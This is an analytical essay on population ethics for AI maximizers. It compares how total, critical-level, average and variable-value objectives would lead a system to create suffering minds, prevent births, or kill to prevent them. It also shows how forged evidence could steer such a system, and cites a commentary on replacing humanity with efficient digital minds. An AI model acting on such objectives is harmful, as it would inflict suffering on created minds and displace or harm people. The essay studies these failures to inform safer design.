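| Option | Critical-level view, c = 10 | Total view |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the station empty | 0 | 0 |
| One mind at −50 | 40 | 50 |
| Seven minds at 1 | 37 | 107 |

Here the system could add nobody, but it creates the suffering life. The benefit to others is the same for both crews, so it raises both options above zero without changing the difference between −60 and −63. Bossert's reply no longer helps, because the unattractive additions now come with a benefit to others. A total maximizer in the same position would create the seven lives worth living.

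This makes the forced case less unusual than it first appears, because the system can have a reason to create minds that are useful to somebody even when nothing compels it to. The case still requires, oddly, that the smaller crew be much worse off and that no third design exist. The work must also require a mind with welfare. If a program without welfare could run the station equally well, that option would have a value of 100 and the system would create nobody.

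### Preventing lives worth living

Other people's plans can make it costly for the system to do nothing. Suppose that somebody else is about to create n lives at a level x between zero and c. Leaving things alone then counts as −n(c − x) instead of 0. If the system could stop this by creating m lives at −y, it would gain by doing so whenever

m(y + c) < n(c − x).

The left side is the loss from creating the suffering lives, and the right side is the loss that creating them avoids. With c at 10, one life at −50 lowers the total by 60. Preventing seven lives at 1 avoids a loss of 63, for a net gain of 3. Preventing six avoids a loss of only 54, so the system would let them be born.

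Once other agents are creating people, inaction leads to one of the two bad additions. Armstrong and Bossert both describe a choice between two such additions, but a reader might naturally picture a neutral option as well. The objective still does not count the suffering life as an improvement, but the alternative to creating it has changed.

How many lives at 1 the system would have to prevent depends on the critical level and on how bad the suffering is. For a single suffering life, the smallest sufficient numbers are:

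| Critical level | One life at −1 | One life at −50 | One life at −1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 53 | 1,003 |
| 5 | 2 | 14 | 252 |
| 10 | 2 | 7 | 113 |
| 20 | 2 | 4 | 54 |

On this view, it always takes at least two lives worth living to be worse than one suffering life, because a suffering life lies further below c. But raising c sharply reduces the number needed. A designer has a reason to raise it, because a critical level barely above zero hardly escapes the Repugnant Conclusion. The view would still rank an enormous population of lives just above that level over any population of excellent ones. A higher c avoids this, but the maximizer would then create a suffering life to avoid a smaller number of modestly good ones.

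In a small population, the opportunity to prevent seven lives by creating one may never arise. The hazard is more serious if the future is likely to contain many people whose lives are modestly good. *Reducing existential risks or wild animal suffering?* cites estimates of up to 10³² future human lives, 10¹⁶ of them on Earth. The essay assumes these lives would be long and happy. But suppose that one in ten thousand of the 10¹⁶ would have a welfare of 1, and that the system could prevent exactly those. Preventing those trillion lives would avoid a loss of 9 trillion units, enough to outweigh the creation of almost 150 billion lives at −50.

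Uncertainty would reduce these numbers but not change the pattern. Blackorby and colleagues note that their principles can be extended to actions with uncertain consequences, and a common way to do this is to weight each outcome by its probability. A one-in-a-million chance of preventing that trillion lives would then be worth 9 million units, enough to outweigh the creation of almost 150,000 lives at −50.

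Preventing a life raises the system's total only if that life would be below c. Preventing a life at 30 lowers the total by 20, so a method that prevented equal numbers of lives at 1 and at 30 would lower it by 11 per pair. Raising a life from 1 to 11 turns −9 into +1, a gain of 10, while preventing it gains only 9, so the system would improve the life if both options took the same resources. The danger therefore arises when the future holds many mediocre lives that the system can prevent but cannot much improve.

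Animals could further increase the number of such lives. The essay cites estimates of between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ insects alive today and suggests that many wild animals have lives below zero. If some have lives slightly above zero, how they count depends on the critical level applied to them. Cato and Ishida report that defenders of critical levels usually set a lower one for animals than for humans, arguing that animals cannot care about their past and future as people can. A lower level may not help much with this many animals. If 10¹⁷ insects had lives at 0.1 and their critical level were only 0.2, together they would contribute −10¹⁶ to the total.

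Setting the critical level for insects at exactly zero would remove that loss, but Cato and Ishida prove that for any human population, however happy, some larger population of insects with barely good lives would then be better. A designer would face a similar choice about very simple digital minds, if such minds had welfare.

#### Why the system would usually use other means

A maximizer compares each method of preventing births with the best alternative, and creating suffering lowers its objective a lot. It could instead offer contraception, persuade people to have fewer children or decline to build the computers on which new minds would run. Each of these might make existing people worse off, but none adds a life that counts as −60.

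Suppose the critical level is 10 and the best method without suffering would prevent 1,000 lives at 1, a gain of 9,000. Another method would prevent 1,006 such lives but create one life at −50. Its net gain is 9,054 − 60 = 8,994, so the system rejects it. If it would prevent 1,007 lives, the net gain is 9,003 and the system adopts it. A method that creates suffering lives must prevent enough extra lives to outweigh them, but the extra lives can be a small fraction of the total. If the alternative prevents a trillion lives, a method that is better by one part in a billion prevents a thousand more, which is enough to outweigh creating 149 lives at −50.

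Harm to existing people can also lead the system to create a suffering life. If a ban on having children lowered the welfare of a thousand people by 0.1 units each, it would count as −100. A method that instead produced one life at −50 would count as −60 after subtracting the critical level, which is better by 40. The objective gives the system no reason to treat the suffering life as a different kind of loss.

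It is hard to think of a method that works only because somebody suffers. One mind might take up hardware that seven others would have used, but a program without welfare could do the same. Visible misery might deter people from creating more minds, but a convincing simulation of misery might deter them just as well. A threat by another agent is perhaps a better candidate. For example, the agent might offer to cancel seven mediocre lives in return for one terrible one. Such bargains seem improbable, and they would require a partner who wanted the suffering.

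When the system does use suffering as a means, the formula gives it a reason to use fewer victims, because each new life subtracts c from the total before its welfare is counted. With c at 10, six lives at −1 count as −66 and one life at −50 counts as −60, so the system would choose the single severe case. On the total view, the values are −6 and −50, so a system maximizing total welfare would choose the six mild cases. In other respects, the critical-level view benefits the victim, since any reduction in suffering that did not interfere with the purpose would count as a gain, as would ending the life once its remaining years were expected to contain only pain.

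### Why killing does not undo a birth

Although lives below c count as losses, the system does not gain by killing the people living them if its objective ranks complete histories and so counts everyone who ever lives. Killing someone then shortens a life without reducing the number of lives, as Blackorby and colleagues point out.

Suppose that a person would have a lifetime welfare of 1 if left alone and 0.4 if killed early. The person counts as −9 in the first case and −9.6 in the second, so killing them makes the outcome worse. The system can avoid the loss of 9 only by not creating the person.

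The protection disappears if a designer applies the formula only to the people alive at a given moment. A person whose welfare is 1 during some period would then count as −9 in that period and as nothing after dying, so a painless death would count as a gain of 9. Blackorby and colleagues warn that population principles applied to single periods can imply that people whose lives are worth living should be killed. Their example is the average view, under which painlessly killing anyone below the average would count as an improvement. A system that scored the current population at regular intervals would have this fault, whatever its designers thought about population ethics.

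Even a system that evaluates complete histories can raise its total by killing someone to prevent births. Suppose someone will live at 60 and have three children at 1, each 9 below the critical level. An early death that reduced the parent's welfare to 40 would lower the total by 20 but avoid a loss of 27 from the children. Contraception would raise the total by nearly 27 because it would barely affect the parent's welfare, so the system would choose that if it could. Counting all lives therefore removes the direct reason for killing, but the system still has an indirect reason when it has no gentler way to prevent births.

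### Suffering as a by-product

A system might also create suffering lives because the process that creates excellent lives produces them too. Suppose that a process for starting new minds yields one life at −50 for each life at 100, and that no known method prevents the lives at −50. A maximizer with a critical level of 10 counts the pair as 90 − 60 = +30 and runs the process. A total maximizer counts it as 100 − 50 = +50 and also runs the process.

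The total view never implies the Sadistic Conclusion, so that conclusion cannot explain the by-product case. The case comes from adding up welfare across people, which allows one person's happiness to make up for another's misery. The total view counts adding N lives with a combined welfare of S as an improvement if S is above zero, while the critical-level view does so only if S is above c × N. A total maximizer would therefore add every package that a critical-level maximizer would add to an otherwise unaffected population, but the reverse does not hold. With c = 10, for example, adding one life at −50 and 51 lives at 1 counts as +1 on the total view and −519 on the critical-level view.

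The essay on existential risk and wild animals uses a more extreme example against the total view. A million people could have the happiest possible lives, or the same million could live in extreme misery alongside a very large number of new people with lives barely worth living. If the happy lives have a welfare of 100, the miserable ones −100 and the new ones 1, the total view ranks the second outcome higher once there are more than 200 million new people. With c at 10, the critical-level view never does, because each new person makes the second outcome worse.

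It would reach the same verdict if the new people lived at 11. Each would then count as +1, so slightly more than 200 million would again be enough. A critical level raises how good a life must be to offset suffering, but enough lives above that level can still offset any amount of suffering.

Few people would reject every choice that creates suffering lives as a by-product. Parents accept some risk that a child will have a terrible life, and the essay allows that one miserable future person would not be a good enough reason to prevent everyone else's happy existence. The objection is that a maximizer would accept suffering lives on a large scale, and would do so whenever the sum is positive.

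Settling other planets is a possible example. According to the essay, settlers might bring ecosystems that contain a great many suffering animals. Suppose a settlement has a billion people at 100 and a trillion small animals at −0.01. Its value is +90 billion on the total view, and +80 billion on a critical-level view with c at 10 for people and zero for animals. If the critical level for animals were 1 instead, each animal would contribute −1.01, and the settlement's value would be −920 billion. The amount of suffering is the same in all three calculations. The last total is negative mainly because of the number of animals, and would be negative even if they all had slightly good lives.

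The two kinds of maximizer also choose differently when something valuable can come with different by-products. Suppose that a hundred lives at 100 must come with either one life at −50 or seven lives at 1. The critical-level maximizer chooses the suffering life, by 8,940 to 8,937, and the total maximizer chooses the seven good lives, by 10,007 to 9,950. As with the useful research station, the critical-level maximizer accepts suffering that a total maximizer would avoid, because the suffering lowers its score less than the other by-product would.

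### Unusual options and large numbers

A strictly forced addition happens only when the system cannot avoid adding people, create fewer of them or give them better lives. This situation is unusual, and it would be rarer for a more capable system, which generally has more options. In the useful station case, the system can choose to add nobody, but it still cannot create fewer people or give them better lives. A critical-level maximizer with wide control over how minds are made would most likely create a few lives above c in such cases, or none.

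Almost any process that creates billions of lives will produce some with welfare below zero as a by-product, and a critical-level maximizer will accept them as long as the other lives are good enough. But additive objectives in general carry this hazard, and a positive critical level makes the test for expansion stricter.

As the expected number of modestly good lives grows, a critical-level maximizer gains proportionally more by preventing them, while preventing seven still offsets creating one life at −50. But a system with the power to affect so many lives should also have more ways to prevent them without making anyone suffer. At that scale, the maximizer would have a strong and constant reason to prevent modestly good lives, but it would create suffering to do so only where that worked at least slightly better than every alternative.

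## Calculations with background populations: when an average maximizer adds suffering lives unforced

A critical-level maximizer creates suffering lives only under some pressure, such as a useful job that needs a crew or a wave of mediocre births that it can prevent. An average maximizer may do so under no pressure at all. Suppose that N people exist with average welfare a, and k more arrive with average welfare m. The average then changes by

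k(m − a) / (N + k).

This is positive exactly when m is above a. The zero level does not appear in the formula, so if a is negative, adding a group made up entirely of suffering lives can count as an improvement.

### When the existing average is below zero

Parfit (1984) gives an example of this in *Reasons and Persons* called Hell Three, in which tyrants promise their victims that any new children will suffer slightly less than they do. If a thousand victims live at −80 and one tyrant lives at 50, the average is about −79.9. A child at −79 would raise it, so the average view implies that the victims ought to have the child. With ten tyrants, the average would be about −78.7, and the same child would lower it. Parfit objects that the average view makes the decision depend on irrelevant facts about other people's lives, and the number of happy tyrants is surely such a fact.

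In Hell Three, the average maximizer violates the Negative Mere Addition Principle, which is a worse fault than the Sadistic Conclusion and a distinct one. The Sadistic Conclusion compares two additions, and adding nobody may be better than either. In Hell Three, the maximizer ranks adding the suffering child above adding nobody, so Bossert's reply that both additions are unattractive from the start does not apply. Nor does a trade-off between numbers and quality make this ranking more acceptable, since one child is enough to produce it.

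The maximizer may even create suffering lives when it could create happy ones. Suppose that a hundred people live at −10, and a system can create either a thousand lives at −5, ten lives at 10, or nobody.

| Outcome | Average view | Total view | Critical-level view, c = 2 | Ng's rule, k = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add nobody | −10 | −1,000 | −1,200 | −100 |
| Add 1,000 lives at −5 | −5.5 | −6,000 | −8,200 | −54.5 |
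| Add ten lives at 10 | −8.2 | −900 | −1,120 | −81.8 |

The average maximizer creates the thousand suffering lives and makes total welfare six times worse. A system that follows Ng's variable-value rule does the same, since the rule is almost equivalent to the average view at this population size. Total and critical-level maximizers create the ten happy lives.

More happy lives would change the result. Thirty lives at 10 would bring the average to about −5.4 and outrank the thousand lives at −5. Thirty-four would outrank any number of lives at −5, because they would raise the average above −5, which adding lives at −5 can never do.

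Helping the hundred people would also be far more effective than adding anyone. Raising each of them from −10 to −5 would bring the average to −5 and would take only 500 units of added welfare. An average maximizer that could reach the existing sufferers would usually help them first. But it cannot help people who are dead or too far away to reach, and they count in the average too.

### How a large background turns the average into a critical level

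Parfit used another pair of cases to show how little the number of people suffering can matter on the average view. In Hell One, the last generation is ten innocent people who each suffer terrible pain for fifty years. In Hell Two, the last generation is ten million people who each suffer just as badly for one day less. If we average over that generation alone, Hell Two is better, although it contains nearly a million times as much suffering.

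The ranking changes if we count earlier generations that were large and happy. Ten million terrible lives then pull the average down much further than ten do. Tarsney and Thomas prove more generally that, with a large enough background population, the average view ranks additions as would a critical-level view whose critical level is the background's average welfare.

The proof starts from the formula for the change in the average, k(m − a)/(N + k). The numerator is the value that a critical-level view gives to the added group when the critical level is a. The denominator differs between two options only because they add different numbers of people. When N is far larger than either number, the denominators are practically equal, so the ranking depends on the numerators.

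The theorem also gives the size at which the agreement begins. Let X and Y be two possible additions, with kX and kY people, and let VX and VY be their values on the critical-level view with c = a. If VX is higher, the average view also ranks X higher whenever

N > (kX × VY − kY × VX) / (VX − VY).

In the example above, the critical level is −10, so a thousand lives at −5 count as 5,000 and ten lives at 10 count as 200. The threshold is (1,000 × 200 − 10 × 5,000) / 4,800, or 31.25, so the system chooses the suffering lives when the background contains at least 32 people at −10.

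A larger background makes the system harder to win over with happy lives. The table shows how many lives at 10 would be needed to outrank a thousand at −5 when everyone in the background lives at −10:

| Background population | Lives at 10 needed |
|---|---|
| 100 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 143 |
| 10,000 | 233 |
| 1,000,000 | 250 |

With a critical level of −10, a life at 10 counts as 20 and a life at −5 counts as 5. Four of these suffering lives therefore raise the objective as much as one happy life, and in a large world the gains from adding more of them do not level off.

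An average maximizer's behavior in a large world depends on the sign of the background average. If the average is positive, the maximizer behaves like one with a positive critical level and creates suffering lives only in the forced, prevention and by-product cases. If the average is zero, it behaves like a total maximizer. If the average is negative, it behaves like a maximizer with a negative critical level and counts adding suffering lives above that level as a gain. Tarsney and Thomas point out that for almost any two welfare levels, however good one and bad the other, some background population makes it better to add people at the bad level.

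Variable-value views converge in the same way, but no single population threshold applies to all of them. The factor that multiplies average welfare can stay nearly linear up to an arbitrarily large population, so such a view can resemble the total view in a very large world and the average view only in a still larger one.

Rank-discounted utilitarianism gives extra weight to the worst off. Under this view, adding a suffering life always makes a population worse, because the new person's negative welfare outweighs any gain from giving less weight to the suffering of people who are better off. A system maximizing this value would therefore never add just a suffering life when it could add nobody. However, Tarsney and Thomas show that in a large world, adding anyone below the level of the best-off background life will often count as a loss. One life slightly below that level can lower the value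 so much that no number of even better lives makes up for it. They call this the Snobbish Conclusion and think it crazy. It would give a maximizer a strong motive to prevent excellent lives.

#### Paying for a future of suffering

A large background population also makes survival matter more to an average maximizer. Tarsney and Thomas calculate how much welfare the present generation should give up to lower the risk of a catastrophe that would prevent a large future population. They assume that ten billion present people have an average welfare of 1, that 10¹⁷ future people would have an average of 2, that the background average is 0, and that the chance of catastrophe is even. They rank risky options by expected average welfare, which is the sum of the average welfare in each possible outcome multiplied by that outcome's probability.

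With no background population, the exchange rate is about 2, so a one-percentage-point cut in the risk is worth a loss of about 0.02 units per living person. The rate rises to about 4,000 with a background of 10¹³ and to about 20 million with 10²⁰. At a rate of 20 million, cutting the risk by one in 20 million would justify taking one unit from every living person, which is all the welfare they have on average.

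Subtracting the same amount from everyone's welfare never changes a ranking on the average view. If we take 3 units from each life in this calculation, the background averages −3, the present generation −2 and the future population −1. The exchange rate is still about 20 million. An average maximizer in such a world would make living people much worse off in exchange for a tiny increase in the chance that 10¹⁷ suffering lives come to exist.

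### How many lives the background contains, and how good they are

Demographers estimate that around 10¹¹ humans have ever lived, more than ten times the number alive now. For wild mammals, Tarsney and Thomas assume a population of at least 10¹¹ at any time since the extinction of the dinosaurs 66 million years ago, with one in ten dying each year, which gives 6.6 × 10¹⁷ past mammals. They deliberately set both the population and the death rate low, and infant mortality alone makes the true death rate higher for most species. A similar calculation for all vertebrates over 500 million years gives 5 × 10²⁰.

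Arguably, a mouse should count as less than one subject. The philosopher Shelly Kagan has suggested a weight of one fiftieth, which would reduce the weighted count of mammals to about 10¹⁶. Weighting them by lifespan and number of cortical neurons would reduce it to about 10¹³, still a thousand times the present human population. Tarsney and Thomas object that such weights conflict with the ideal of equal consideration.

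Life elsewhere could outnumber all of this. The universe appears to be more than a hundred times larger than the part anyone from Earth could ever reach. If life arises independently in many places, at least 99 per cent of it is beyond our reach and so belongs to the background. Tarsney and Thomas are much less confident of this than of their count of past animals, since nobody has found life beyond Earth. The universe may also be infinite, in which case an average maximizer would first need a definition of the average of infinitely many lives.

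There is much less evidence about how good these lives are. Tarsney and Thomas call any claim about it enormously speculative and offer two hypotheses. On the first, the background population consists mainly of small animals, most of which die very young. Their average welfare is then close to zero and, at least for a hedonist, plausibly below it, as Ng and the philosopher Oscar Horta have argued. On the second, the background population consists mainly of advanced alien civilizations, and average welfare could be very high, very low or anything in between. Tarsney and Thomas cite the philosopher Toby Ord for the possibility of a very high average, and Kaj Sotala and Lukas Gloor, who have written on the risk of astronomical suffering, for the possibility of a very low one.

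If only Earth's past counts, the sign depends heavily on how we count animals. Suppose, generously, that the 10¹¹ past humans had an average welfare of 50. The overall average would be negative if the average animal life fell below these levels:

| Animals included | Number, after any weighting | Level at which the overall average reaches zero |
|---|---|---|
| Vertebrates, each counting as one | 5 × 10²⁰ | −0.00000001 |
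| Mammals, each counting as one | 6.6 × 10¹⁷ | −0.000008 |
| Mammals, each counting as 1/50 | 10¹⁶ | −0.0005 |
| Mammals, weighted by neurons and lifespan | 10¹³ | −0.5 |

When each mammal counts as one, human happiness barely affects the sign of the background average, which is negative if the average animal life is even slightly bad. Human happiness has a real effect on the sign only when animals are discounted most heavily. If most animals have lives slightly worth living, the average is positive in every row.

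If the background average is slightly negative, adding suffering lives can raise it, but only if they are mildly bad. With an average of −0.1, a life at −0.05 counts as a gain of 0.05, while a life at −1 counts as a loss of 0.9. A life at 100 counts as a gain of 100.1, as much as about 2,000 lives at −0.05. The maximizer would therefore create excellent lives unless each mildly bad one took less than about a two-thousandth of the resources. Two kinds of human life seem unlikely to differ that much. It is easier to imagine such a difference between a rich digital mind and an extremely simple one, if the simple one had any welfare at all.

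However, the limit applies only to the added group's mean. If a process yields one life at −50 for every 999 lives at exactly zero, the group's mean is −0.05. The maximizer with a background average of −0.1 therefore counts running the process as an improvement, even though the group contains severe suffering and no happiness. A total maximizer would not run the process.

#### When the system is unsure about the background

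A real system would not know the background population's average welfare, so it would have to act on probabilities. If it maximizes expected average welfare, possible small background populations influence its choices far more than large ones, because one extra life changes the average of a small population much more.

Suppose the system is 99 per cent confident that 10³⁰ happy aliens exist with an average welfare of 50. It assigns the remaining 1 per cent to a universe with only 10¹⁸ subjects, mostly animals, whose welfare averages −0.1. Adding one life at −0.05 would raise the average in the small universe and lower it in the large one. Weighted by probability, the gain is about 5 × 10⁻²² and the loss about 5 × 10⁻²⁹. The gain is about ten million times the loss, so the system creates the suffering life even though it is nearly certain that the true average is 50.

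Tarsney and Thomas mention an alternative rule that divides expected total welfare by expected population size. Under this rule, the large universe dominates both sums, so the relevant average is almost exactly 50 and the system does not create the suffering life. Two designers who both meant to build an average maximizer could therefore get opposite behaviour because they handled risk differently, without either having seen that as an ethical choice.

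Other agents could exploit this dependence on distant facts. Tarsney and Thomas imagine average utilitarians in the Milky Way and total utilitarians in the Andromeda Galaxy, who can exchange messages but nothing else. The Andromedans create an astronomical number of lives with welfare close to zero and send proof of it, after which the average utilitarians have to behave like total utilitarians. Similarly, proof of an enormous miserable population could make an average maximizer count adding moderately suffering lives as a gain. Tarsney and Thomas don't consider the vulnerability a weighty objection, because nearly every agent can be exploited in some way. But if the maximizer is a machine that can create minds, forged evidence might be enough to make it create suffering ones.

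### Averaging over the future only

It seems odd that a decision about new lives should depend on dinosaurs or aliens. Parfit made the same objection using ancient Egypt. If the Egyptians lived very well, having a child today is more likely to lower the average, but he argued that research in Egyptology cannot be relevant to whether we should have children. A designer might therefore have the system average only over lives its choices could still affect.

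Parfit considers two such restrictions. Averaging over those who live after we act would favour killing everyone but the best-off. Averaging over all present and future people avoids that but faces a case he calls How Only France Survives. A disease makes nearly everyone sterile, and French scientists produce only enough antidote for France. The other nations die out, and the French are slightly worse off without them. Everyone in those nations would have had a life well worth living, but slightly worse than French lives, so their absence is an improvement on the average view.

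Tarsney and Thomas add an example in which restricting the average to the future leads an agent to create a suffering life. The agent must first create either one person at 0, who will die before a second choice, or one person at −1, who will live after it. At the second choice, an agent with the same objective creates either three people at 5 or one at 6.

If the first agent creates the person at 0, the second no longer counts that life and creates the one person at 6, since 6 is above 5. The first agent counts both lives, so its average is 3. If the first agent creates the person at −1 instead, the second must count that life. Adding three people at 5 then gives an average of 3.5 and adding one at 6 gives 2.5, so the second agent creates the three. The first agent prefers 3.5 to 3, so it creates the suffering life. Both agents would have preferred the person at 0 followed by the three at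 5 to this outcome.

The two agents could be one system at different times. A system able to bind its later choices could avoid the problem, but a designer would have to build in that ability.

An average maximizer that ignored the past entirely would still have a large background population of small, short-lived animals, because most choices hardly affect how many wild animals will live at each welfare level over the next hundred years. Tarsney and Thomas estimate that this population includes at least 10¹² mammals or 10¹⁴ vertebrates.

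### Calibrating variable-value views

Variable-value views behave like the total view in small populations, which might make them seem safer, but how small the population must be depends on a parameter that their defenders rarely specify. *What calibrating variable-value population ethics suggests* (Spears and Stefánsson, 2024) calculates the value this parameter would need for such a view to give an acceptable answer in one realistic case.

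They start from the judgement that adding one happy present-day professor, with no effect on anyone else, does not make the world worse. They think most people would still accept this even if the future turned out to be vast and splendid. To represent such a world, they assume 120 billion past people with an average welfare of 1, a billion excellent present-day lives at 2 and a trillion future people at 10. The professor's life is at 2, well below the overall average of about 9, so the average view implies that adding the professor makes the world worse.

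The first rule they test multiplies average welfare by 1 − e^(−N/α), where N is the population size. The larger α is, the longer the rule behaves like the total view. The professor counts as a loss unless α is at least about 2.35 trillion. Under the second rule, rank-discounted utilitarianism, the professor counts as a loss unless each life's weight is at least 0.999999999999777 times that of the next worse-off life.

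With the parameters at these minimum values, Spears and Stefánsson test for the Repugnant Conclusion by asking how many people, each with 1 per cent of the welfare of a very well-off person, would make a better population than ten billion very well-off people. The answer is just over a trillion on the total view, 1.30 trillion on the first rule and 1.13 trillion on the second. They conclude that both rules become nearly totalist, and that anyone who rejects the total view as repugnant should find these rules repugnant too.

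The argument requires only the judgement that the professor's life would be no loss if the future were splendid, not that the future will be splendid. Spears and Stefánsson acknowledge that one way to avoid the argument is to cap how much any one life can add to a population's value. Some enormous gains to people who are already well off would then count for nothing.

A rule can match the total view for ten billion people and still lead to the Sadistic Conclusion in a world of a trillion. The calibration set the smallest permitted α so that the first rule counts a life at 2 as neither a gain nor a loss. For small additions to the imagined world, the rule therefore works like a critical-level view with c at about 2. One life at −1 counts as about −3, while four lives at 1, the average for past lives in the calculation, count as about −4, so the rule ranks adding the suffering life higher.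 A much larger α would shrink the problem. At an α of 100 trillion, the effective critical level falls to about 0.05.

Spears and Stefánsson count only humans. They find it far from clear how to bring animal welfare into population ethics, though they don't consider it unimportant. Including animals would undo the calibration. If we add 6.6 × 10¹⁷ past mammals at −0.001 each, the overall average falls just below zero even with a trillion splendid future lives. The professor's life then raises the average, so the judgement about the professor rules out no value of α. The number of these mammals is also almost 300,000 times the calibrated α. At that population size the first rule has already become the average view, and it would count adding suffering lives as an improvement if their welfare were slightly above −0.001.

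### Whose lives count, and where zero lies

The number of welfare subjects affects these results more than any other input. Tarsney and Thomas allow that some invertebrates may have welfare, and insects alone could outnumber all the vertebrates in their estimate. A theory of welfare that excludes fish, or includes nematodes, can change the background average more than all human experience to date has.

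The zero level determines which lives count as suffering, but it does not affect which lives an average maximizer adds. Suppose an average maximizer estimates the background average at 0.1 and can add a trillion minds at 0.2. It adds them. If a life with nothing good or bad in it would actually score 0.3 on the system's scale, every one of those minds has a life of suffering. A total maximizer with the same faulty scale would also add them, but it would stop once somebody corrected the scale. The average maximizer would continue, because subtracting 0.3 from every life leaves the new minds just as far above the average.

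## Comparison with a maximizer that accepts the Repugnant Conclusion

A designer can rule out the Sadistic Conclusion by giving a system the total view, which always ranks adding lives worth living above adding suffering lives. The total view implies the Repugnant Conclusion, but that conclusion, like the Sadistic Conclusion, is only a ranking. What a total maximizer would build depends on its options, so it would not necessarily fill the universe with minds whose lives are barely worth living.

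### What a total maximizer would build

Parfit's comparison ignores what the two populations would cost. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a life at welfare w costs 1 + w² units of resources. The 1 is the cost of running any mind at all, and the w² makes each further gain in welfare dearer than the last. A budget of B then pays for B/(1 + w²) lives, and on the total view their value is

B × w / (1 + w²).

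Welfare per unit of resources is highest at w = 1. A life at w = 0.1 takes about half the resources of a life at w = 1 but has only a tenth of the welfare. A life at w = 10 has ten times the welfare but takes about fifty times the resources.

A critical-level maximizer looks for the highest value of (w − c)/(1 + w²), which it finds at w = c + √(c² + 1), or about 4.2 when c is 2. An average maximizer that starts from an empty world spends everything on one life, because a second would take resources from the first and lower the average. With a budget of 1,000, the results are:

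| Objective | Lives created | Welfare of each | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | 500 | 1 | 500 |
| Critical-level view, c = 2 | 53 | 4.2 | 224 |
| Average view, empty world | 1 | 31.6 | 31.6 |

The last row would change if the background population were large, because the average view would then work like a critical-level view and could favour creating many lives.

The total maximizer keeps each life's welfare well above zero because every mind uses a fixed amount of resources however happy it is, so barely good lives yield little welfare per unit of resources. If that fixed amount is F instead of 1, the best welfare level is √F, so F = 10,000 leads to lives at 100 and F = 0.0001 leads to lives at 0.01. The total maximizer would therefore create the crowded world of the Repugnant Conclusion if running a mind took almost no resources but making it happier took a lot. If a life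 at w required only 1 + w, welfare per unit of resources would keep rising with w, and the total maximizer would put all its resources into a single enormously happy mind, if physics allowed one.

Shulman and Bostrom (2021), in *Sharing the world with digital minds*, discuss mass-produced minds that might draw vast collective benefits from relatively small amounts of resources. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* objects that they conflate individual minds that turn resources into welfare better than any human can with populations that outweigh humanity by sheer numbers. A total maximizer would pick whichever of the two gave the most welfare per unit of resources.

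A guest commentary, AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), argues that a system maximizing total welfare would fill the cosmos with ecstatic AIs and might let humanity die out to make room. The commentary is polemical, and its case that such views are common among AI developers relies heavily on personal connections and one researcher's rough estimates, but its warning about humanity doesn't depend on that case. If a human life at welfare 50 uses 1,000 units of resources, it yields 0.05 units of welfare per unit, a tenth of what the total maximizer gets from its minds at welfare 1. Replacing people can also raise a critical-level maximizer's score. With c at 2, the human life scores 0.048 per unit of resources and a mind at welfare 4.2 scores about 0.12. Replacing humans with minds that need fewer resources is a danger of additive objectives in general.

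The two objectives recommend different actions when very simple minds can be created. Suppose a rich mind at welfare 10 takes 1,000 units of resources to create, and an extremely simple one at welfare 0.001 takes 0.01. The simple mind gives ten times as much welfare per unit, so the total maximizer would create simple minds in enormous numbers, even if it assigned only an 11 per cent probability to their having any welfare. A critical-level maximizer with c set at 2 would never create them for their own sake.

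### The Very Repugnant Conclusion

Every life in these examples so far has been worth living. But the total view can also favor large-scale suffering, because it implies the Very Repugnant Conclusion, which Arrhenius introduced in 2003. This says that for any population of excellent lives, there is a better population made up of terrible lives and enough lives barely worth living.

One example is the earlier comparison between a million very happy lives and the same million people in misery alongside more than 200 million barely good lives. Worse suffering takes more barely good lives to outweigh, but the number is always finite. Those barely good lives may also contain great suffering. A life at 0.01 might contain 100 units of happiness and 99.99 of torment, and a formula that uses only each life's net welfare would value it the same as a mild, dull life at 0.01.

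A total maximizer would still prefer to leave out the terrible lives, and would accept them only when they come with something it values more, such as faster settlement of space. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, cite Bostrom's estimate that every second of delay in settling space loses 10¹⁴ potential lives. A superintelligence that maximized total welfare and took this figure literally might build its colonizing robots with components that suffer, if designing painless ones took longer.

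If each of those potential lives would have a welfare of 50, saving one second justifies up to 50 trillion lives at −100. A critical level of 2 lowers that limit only to about 47 trillion. A critical level blocks the trade only when the future lives would fall below it.

Ordinary variation in welfare can also cause suffering, and here the critical level makes a large difference. The cost illustration assumed that every life turns out exactly as designed. Suppose instead that welfare is normally distributed around the design level with a standard deviation of 2, and that costs stay the same. Both additive objectives keep the same designs, because deviations above and below that level cancel in the sum. But about 31 per cent of the total maximizer's 500 lives, or roughly 154, now fall below zero, compared with about one of the critical-level maximizer's lives. The total maximizer aims for lives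 close to zero, so small misfortunes push many of them below it. If the fixed cost of a mind were 100 instead of 1, the total maximizer would aim for lives at 10, and almost none would fall below zero.

The two maximizers also differ in how much of their budget they would give up to prevent bad lives. Suppose a process creates 99 minds at welfare 10 for every one at −100, and screening would prevent the bad ones but use up part of the budget. A hundred unscreened minds have a total welfare of 890, compared with 1,000 if all were at 10, so the total maximizer will give up at most 11 per cent of its budget for screening. The limit is about 14 per cent with a critical level of 2 and 22 per cent with a level of 5, because a critical-level maximizer assigns less value to each mind at 10 that it forgoes.

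Sotala and Gloor distinguish outcomes with astronomical amounts of suffering from outcomes in which, over all of history, more people have mostly unhappy lives than mostly happy ones. They think a classical utilitarian, who maximizes total happiness minus suffering, might accept the first kind for the sake of greater happiness but would always avoid the second. But the total view sums welfare, however many of the lives are unhappy. Nine lives at −10 and one at 100 have a total of +10, so a total maximizer would add all ten rather than nobody, and could keep adding such groups forever. With a critical level c of 2, the same group counts as −10, so a critical-level maximizer would add nobody instead.

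### Whether the other views escape

Spears and Budolfson (2021), in *Repugnant conclusions*, deny that the total view is special in this respect. Standard definitions of the Repugnant Conclusion compare two whole populations that have nobody in common. In practice, every choice leaves some people unaffected, at least the dead. The economist Partha Dasgupta calls choices with no unaffected people "Genesis problems" and dismisses them as the wrong problem to study.

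Spears and Budolfson don't go that far, but their definition allows for an unaffected population. A rule implies the Very Repugnant Conclusion if, for any group of excellent lives and any group of terrible lives, there is some unaffected population for which the rule ranks adding the terrible lives and enough barely good lives above adding the excellent lives. They prove that a complete and transitive ranking implies this conclusion if it ignores people's identities, satisfies a principle they call Aggregation, and meets either of two conditions about the zero level.

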